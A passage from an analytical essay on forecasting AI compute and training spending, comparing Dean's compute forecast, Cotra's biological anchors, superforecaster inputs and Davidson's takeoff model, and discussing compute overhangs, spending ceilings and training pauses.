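*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies develop superintelligent systems by the end of that year, relies on the same two sources of growth. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow

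$$2.25 \times 1.5 \approx 3.4\text{-fold a year}$$

That is a fortyfold increase over three years. About a factor of ten comes from new chips, and a factor of four comes from the share rising from 5% to about 20%.

Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 in the growth of the world's stock, and larger production for a factor of 1.65. Dean thought packaging and memory makers could double their capacity each year, but lowered his estimate because each generation of chips is harder to make. He also expected TSMC's supply of silicon wafers, the discs from which it cuts chips, to become the main constraint after 2027 and slow production growth to a factor of about 1.25. SemiAnalysis described wafers for TSMC's newest large-scale process as already in short supply in spring 2026, so the slowdown could come earlier than he expected.

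Dean's forecast of the world's stock of AI computing power has been close so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in early January, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million for the end of 2025. Dean expected 40 million by the end of 2026, somewhat below the 53 million that the sales trend implies.

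Investment in 2026 is further above Dean's forecast than the growth in computing capacity is. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres that year and add 25 million H100-equivalents. Investment is approaching $1 trillion, two thirds more than forecast, but if the sales trend continues, it will add about 33 million H100-equivalents, one third more than forecast. Part of the difference is probably a matter of definition, since AI capex includes buildings and equipment for chips that will arrive later. Higher prices for memory and servers would also reduce the capacity added per dollar.

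Dean's forecast for individual training runs looks too high. He expected the leading company to finish a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, eight times the compute used for Grok 4 and four times the informal guess for the largest run of the year. Developers publish too little to rule out such a run. But Dean assumed that 40% of the leading company's compute would go to training runs, while Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company can therefore have as many chips as Dean expected and still train a much smaller model.

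## What the gap implies for timelines

Forecasters often predict when powerful AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train, then working out when somebody could pay for it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, dollar costs also help show who could afford to develop transformative AI, and so who might do it first. An unused budget affects both when powerful AI arrives and who develops it first, because whoever holds the money can bring the date forward by deciding to spend it.

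The forecasting models multiply three quantities:

$$\text{effective training compute} = \text{dollars} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result since some base year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10²⁸ "2020 FLOP". If spending, price-performance and efficiency grow by factors of *s*, *p* and *a* a year, an *X*-fold rise in effective compute takes

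$$t = \frac{\ln X}{\ln(s \times p \times a)}\ \text{years}$$

Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar converts spending into compute. Multiplying that by efficiency also assumes that a better method can substitute for extra compute equally well at any scale.

### Spending in the biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra built a forecast of this kind in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, defines transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. She used the date when the computation to train such AI becomes affordable as a proxy for when it arrives. She estimated that computation by comparison with the human brain, human learning and evolution. Her three middle estimates run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, and the full distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

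Hadshar quotes the passages in which Cotra works out how much anyone would spend. They have three parts.

Cotra expected the most expensive training run in 2025 to cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars, which would require spending to double about every six months. She thought excitement about deep learning would lead several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if they had only promising research to show for it.

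Cotra guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and a large technology firm with a market value near $1 trillion could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of that value. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final training run, so she settled on about $100 billion for that compute. Spending would have to double every 2.3 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. Cotra rounds this to two years in her text but uses 2.5 in her best-guess calculation.

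She caps spending on one training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a share based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Once spending reaches that cap, it grows with the economy, at about 3% a year. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, spending would reach the cap around 2047.

In a second post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar objects that the historical megaprojects give an upper bound rather than a median. Governments may never get involved, and a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated. But the ceiling could also be too low, because the largest firms earn money worldwide. World output is nearly four times American GDP, so a ceiling of 1% of world output would allow nearly two more doublings, or four to five more years of growth.

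A commenter on the same post thought spending mattered less than the estimate of how much computation is required. He changed only that estimate in Cotra's model and got a median date of around 2030. The ranges support his view, since growth in spending from $1 billion to the ceiling covers about two and a half orders of magnitude, while the middle estimates of the computation required span seven orders. But under Cotra's estimate, spending still changes the date by decades.

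### What the superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, and in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into that model. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each question.

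| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | $490 million in July 2025 (Grok 4) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years, 2024 to 2050 | About 9 months (growth of 2.4 times a year) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years (growth of 1.3 times a year) |
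| Halving time of the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |

With the superforecasters' figures, the chance that someone can afford the computation by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input.

The superforecasters greatly underestimated spending. Their median for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it, although nobody outside OpenAI could have known. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, at an amortised cost of about $40 million, and the tournament stayed open until the end of October. A doubling time of 8.4 years implies about $300 million for the largest run of 2050, and xAI spent more than that in 2025.

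Their reasons were sensible at the time. Some teams noted that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that technology firms were cutting back. Others thought that a shortage of text would keep models small, or that cheaper chips would make bigger budgets unnecessary. One team extended the 2018 trend, found that a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, and took this as evidence that growth would slow. Growth did slow, but costs still rose by a factor of 2.4 each year.

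Cotra's $1 billion estimate was about twice what Grok 4 cost, or somewhat more after inflation. Hadshar's 2023 guess of $650 million was closer. Cotra also expected spending growth to slow to about 1.3-fold a year after 2025, but there is little sign of that yet. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 1% of American GDP around 2033, some 14 years earlier than in her best-guess calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an analysis that found she had underestimated the overall yearly growth of effective compute.

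The tournament also shows why one can't treat these inputs as independent. Superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, but Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs, so they evidently doubted much else in the model. People who think powerful AI is close will also expect investors to pay more for it, so a low estimate of the computation required usually comes with a high estimate of spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a related Epoch AI model that estimates the computation required from scaling laws and extrapolates the other inputs from historical trends. Its median is 2036, though Epoch's staff do not present this as their considered view.

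### Spending and the speed of takeoff

Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long AI "takeoff" would last. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second kind takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. In the median simulation, developers achieve that increase in three years.

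His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a simpler version with a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude. The growth rates are in orders of magnitude per year.

| Period | Spending | Cheaper compute | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decade before the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| During takeoff | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 gives a takeoff of 2.7 years. Takeoff would last 3.5 years if spending didn't grow at all during it, and 2.3 years if spending kept growing at its earlier pace. In Davidson's central case, growth in spending therefore shortens takeoff by less than a year. AI speeding up research on chips and algorithms has a larger effect. He is very unsure how long takeoff would last, with half a year as the aggressive case and 16 years as the conservative one.

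Spending could grow faster than this if investors or governments "wake up" to what AI is worth, and more slowly once budgets or the supply of chips run out. In the full model, investors wake up when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The effect on timelines depends on how large the overhang is at that point. A hundredfold overhang covers two of the 3.5 orders of magnitude as soon as someone can spend the money, and leaves 1.5 for cheaper compute and better algorithms, which would take about a year and a half at Davidson's rates. With a tenfold overhang, the rest takes two and a half years. In 2020 a large firm could have paid for a hundredfold run out of its yearly budget, but in late 2026 it can afford only about a tenfold one. By this reckoning, growth in the cost of training runs since 2020 has added about a year to the shortest time in which AI could cover the 3.5 orders of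 magnitude.

### A worked example

Suppose the largest run so far is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $490 million, and that each year price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Effective FLOP are the operations a run would have needed at the algorithmic efficiency of the starting date. The table shows how long three spending paths take to reach 10³⁰ and 10³² effective FLOP, and how much the run that reaches each level costs.

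| Spending | Years to 10³⁰ | Cost of that run | Years to 10³² | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.6 | $0.5 billion | 9.0 | $0.5 billion |
| Growing 2.4 times a year | 3.4 | $10 billion | 5.5 | $58 billion |
| Up 400-fold in two years, then flat | 1.7 | $91 billion | 4.6 | $196 billion |

For the second path and the nearer target, the sum is

$$t = \frac{\ln(10^{30} / (5 \times 10^{26}))}{\ln(2.4 \times 1.3 \times 3)} = \frac{7.60}{2.24} \approx 3.4$$

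Once the sudden rise in spending is complete, it is 4.4 years ahead of flat spending, and that lead never grows. Its lead over steady growth shrinks from 1.7 years for a target of 10³⁰ to 0.9 years for 10³². After 6.8 years the steadily growing budget has also risen 400-fold, and steady growth reaches any target above about 2 × 10³³ first. An overhang can therefore make a large difference to the date if the required effective compute is within a few orders of magnitude of the current frontier, but hardly any if it is far beyond.

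The 400-fold rise is also more than anyone could manage in two years. It would end with a run of 3.4 × 10²⁹ actual FLOP, and Epoch AI expected runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ to be feasible only by 2030. Epoch did note that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations could get more electricity than it estimated. A tenfold rise, closer to what a single firm could do in 2026, gains 1.7 years over flat spending.

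With flat spending, algorithmic progress accounts for about four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The example assumes that this progress doesn't depend on the compute budget. If it does, flat spending causes a much longer delay than the table shows.

### When spending can't outgrow the economy

An overhang that speeds up progress while it lasts also implies a slowdown when it is gone. Carey calculated in 2018 when budgets would run out, and other researchers have repeated the exercise with newer trends. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that the hardware cost of one frontier model could in theory exceed American GDP around the mid-2030s (Meyer 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that he projected $140 billion for 2030, which he called "a naive extrapolation". Costs were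 roughly tripling each year at the time. At that rate, $140 billion in 2030 becomes $30 trillion about five years later, which is consistent with Heim's warning.

Timelines are very sensitive to the growth rate. If the $40 million cost of training GPT-4 tripled each year, a training run would cost about $150 billion in 2030. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found, it would cost about $28 billion in 2030 and wouldn't pass American GDP until around 2038. Nobody expects either trend to continue that long. Heim argued that growth has to stop well before then, because to justify spending even 1% of GDP on one run "the capabilities need to be quite good".

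If spending on the largest run could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year instead of 2.4-fold, effective compute in the worked example would grow 4.0-fold a year, down from 9.4-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, progress would continue at 62% of its earlier rate. This assumes algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, drop this assumption. They forecast the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, and researchers improve *A* by running experiments that use compute *E*:

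$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* how much extra experiments help. Efficiency eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the growth rate of the horizon then becomes proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

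The proportionality holds only if, with algorithms fixed, a given percentage increase in compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same methods. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. But two families are a small sample, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the curve seems to flatten a little at the top.

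OpenAI projects that its compute spending will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that projection, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

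In the worked example, this mechanism would cut progress to about a quarter of its earlier rate, rather than 62% of it, once spending grew only with the economy. If spending stayed flat, reaching 10³⁰ would take about 15 years instead of 5.6. People therefore disagree about how much a spending ceiling matters mostly because they disagree about whether algorithmic progress needs growing amounts of compute.

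Recent measurements raise some doubt about strict proportionality. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the horizon was growing more than twice as fast as before. Compute growth does not seem to have sped up nearly as much. Something else may have contributed, such as the extra training developers now do after the initial phase, and those gains could also run out.

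Growth in training compute could slow before growth in budgets does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger clusters take longer to build. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to an existing cluster, while a new data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years, and a very large one up to three. For example, if a developer waits to see how each model turns out before ordering a cluster ten times larger, its compute can grow tenfold a year if each cluster takes one year to build, 3.2-fold if it takes two, and 2.2-fold if it takes three.

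The group behind *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines during 2025, but in August 2026 it reported that they had become slightly shorter. Its model uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder" (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

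### What could lift the ceiling

People who doubt forecasts of a slowdown usually argue that revenue from AI will fund its growth, which may be true for a few years. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied each year, and a model that earns trillions of dollars could justify a run that now looks absurd. If the largest run of 2026 costs $1 billion and the trend continues, the largest of 2031 will cost about $80 billion. If that were 4% of the developer's compute bill, roughly the upper estimate for OpenAI in 2026, the bill would be $2 trillion a year. If the developer gave the run a fifth of its compute, the bill would be $400 billion, but raising the share is another one-time gain.

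Revenue can't outgrow the economy indefinitely either, so the reply eventually depends on the economy growing faster, as it does in Epoch AI's GATE model. Even if the economy grew 20% a year, a spending ceiling of 1% of GDP would rise by a factor of only 1.2 a year, whereas spending now grows by a factor of 2.4. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 4.7 a year instead of 9.4.

A stronger reply is that AI could automate research. Davidson expects AI to double the pace of algorithmic progress during takeoff. In the worked example, efficiency would then grow 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and training would reach 10³⁰ in 3.1 years even if spending didn't grow. That is slightly sooner than with ordinary research and spending that grows 2.4-fold a year.

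Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption, since their main model has compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In an appendix they add researchers' labour *L*, with weight *α*:

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,(\text{growth of } E) + \alpha\,(\text{growth of } L)\Big]$$

They mean human researchers, but AI systems that do research would also count as labour, and their number could grow very fast. If *α* is large, algorithms would keep improving rapidly after growth in compute slows. If it is close to zero, millions of automated researchers would mostly wait for chips to test their ideas on. Davidson thinks a simple analysis supports self-sustaining progress in software, but lists limited compute for experiments as a reason against it.

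### Whether early spending is safer

Sam Altman argued in 2023 that reaching powerful AI sooner could be safer, in part because it would leave less of a compute overhang to drive a sudden jump. Written out in full, the case for spending early has four premises:

1. Some actor could pay for a much larger run than anyone has yet attempted, and this will remain true until somebody does it.
2. If the gap stays open, somebody will close it quickly once the value of AI is obvious.
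3. A rapid rise is more dangerous later, when models are close to dangerous capabilities, than it is now.
4. Spending more now reduces the later jump by enough to make up for bringing powerful AI closer.

Davidson has strengthened the first premise. The gap depends on what share of the world's AI chips the largest run uses, and the number of chips keeps growing, so the gap widens if nobody uses it. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and the largest run stays the same size, the room for a jump grows almost sevenfold in two years. If spending on large runs rises faster, the gap has less time to build up.

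But much of the money spent on AI goes on new chips. Using existing chips for one large run narrows the gap, while ordering more encourages factories to expand and leaves a larger stock that someone could later use for a single run. In 2020 Nvidia would have struggled to supply the chips for a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's. The industry could easily supply them now, because customers have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on its products. OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion are largely for new capacity, so they add to the hardware overhang that Altman argues is dangerous. His company also benefits if people accept his argument.

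Events since 2020 count against the second premise. Investors took several years to react, and they raised their spending in steps. By late 2026, one large firm could no longer suddenly make the largest training run a hundred times larger. A government that felt threatened could still cause a more abrupt increase by pooling privately owned chips.

The third premise has the most support. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons why a fast takeoff is worse:

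- There is less time between clear evidence of danger and the point of no return.
- Safety researchers have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous themselves, when their work is probably most useful.
- AI progress has less time to spread, so one company or country could more easily gain a decisive lead.

The same report describes a downside to avoiding this. For a given training requirement, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because weaker systems have done less to speed up research along the way.

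The worked example illustrates the fourth premise, which is about the terms of that exchange. With steady growth in spending, effective compute reaches 10³⁰ after 3.4 years, and the last tenfold increase takes just over a year. If spending instead stays flat for three years and then starts the 400-fold rise, effective compute reaches 10³⁰ after 3.8 years, but the last tenfold increase takes only six months. Waiting therefore gains five months overall but takes six months off the last tenfold increase. That is a bad exchange if a month of work on nearly dangerous systems is worth more than a month now. It looks better if society mainly needs time for work that can be done without advanced models to study, such as passing laws or setting up regulators. If the jump in spending never comes, waiting gains more than two years.

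The same reasoning applies to the two bills in Congress that would pause training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Suppose such a pause lasted two years while investment, chip improvements and algorithmic research all continued at the example's rates. The first run afterwards could then use about 88 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause. The trend would have reached the same level without a pause, but through several smaller increases instead of one large one.

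A pause would probably also reduce investment, since developers who can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need chips to serve their customers. If spending stayed flat for the two years, the first run afterwards would be 15 times larger instead of 88 times, and the pause would have delayed progress by about nine months. If researchers also made less progress on algorithms because they couldn't test them at scale, the delay would be longer and the jump smaller. A regulator could limit the jump further by raising the permitted size in stages, but a fixed limit on the number of operations becomes looser each year as algorithms improve. With efficiency tripling each year, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve after two years what had required 9 × 10²⁵ at the start.
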